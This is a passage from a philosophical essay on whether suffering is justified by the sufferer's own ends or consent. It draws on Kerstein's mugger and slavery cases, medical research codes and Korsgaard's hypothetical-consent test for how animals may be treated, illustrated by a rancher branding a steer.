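Under a related proposal, suffering is justified only if it is necessary for an end of the individual who suffers. If a patient agrees to a painful knee operation because she wants to walk again, the pain is necessary for her own end, even if the surgeon is operating for the money. This standard therefore does not depend on the goals of the agent, here the surgeon, although it still depends on the patient's.

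Consent also removes most of the danger that someone will redescribe a goal to make suffering count as necessary. Like the rancher who insisted on a permanent mark, a patient who refuses a general anaesthetic because she wants to stay awake makes some pain necessary by defining her goal more narrowly. But she will feel the pain herself, so she has a strong reason to be careful about how she defines it.

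Applied as a general rule, the proposal forbids too much. Kerstein imagines a victim who escapes from two muggers by shoving one into the other. The shoved mugger doesn't share the victim's end and gets no chance to refuse, but hardly anyone would say the victim did wrong. We would have to add an exception for people resisting unjust treatment, and then explain which treatment is unjust.

The consent test may also allow too much. In another of Kerstein's cases, a rich man offers to educate a poor woman's children if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer, wants her children to have the education, and agrees. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, notes that consent binds us only if its content is acceptable, and that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave or let someone kill you. If we reject the woman's consent because no education is worth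 slavery, we are ranking her ends for her. We could avoid that by rejecting it because the rich man is taking unfair advantage of her poverty, but then we need a theory of fairness.

Many sufferers can't consent to anything. Taken literally, the first point of the Nuremberg Code forbids all experiments on young children and unconscious patients, because it requires the subject's own consent and the legal capacity to give it. The World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki relaxed this by letting a legal guardian consent for someone who couldn't. A guardian is supposed to decide for the child's good. An animal's nearest equivalent to a guardian is usually its owner, but in the case of the steer in the pasture, the owner is also the man who wants to brand it.

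Korsgaard proposes that we may treat animals only in ways they would plausibly consent to if they could. She explains that the arrangement must be fair, benefit both sides, and let the animal live something like its natural life. Keeping guide dogs, and perhaps sheep for wool and cows for milk, might meet this standard if people looked after the animals properly. Killing animals for meat or fur wouldn't, nor would torturing them for scientific information.

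Whether an animal would consent depends on what we imagine it wants. Some people volunteer for unpleasant experiments because they want to help strangers, and an equally generous monkey might agree to spend a year in the chair to help stroke patients. Korsgaard's examples make sense only if the monkey cares about its own good and that of the animals close to it. That assumption is sensible, but once we make it, saying that the monkey would consent to an experiment adds little to saying that the experiment is good for the monkey and fair to it.

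Judging what is good for an animal means comparing its pain now with its life later. The pain may be worse than a person's would be because, as Korsgaard points out, an animal can't know that the pain will help it or when it will stop. The bleeding steer has to endure ten units of pain to stay alive. If it would then have years on good grass, the vet should probably go ahead with the burn. But if the rancher is sending it to slaughter next week, the burn would give it only a few more days, and it might be kinder to kill it at once. What is good for the steer therefore depends on what the rancher plans to do with it.
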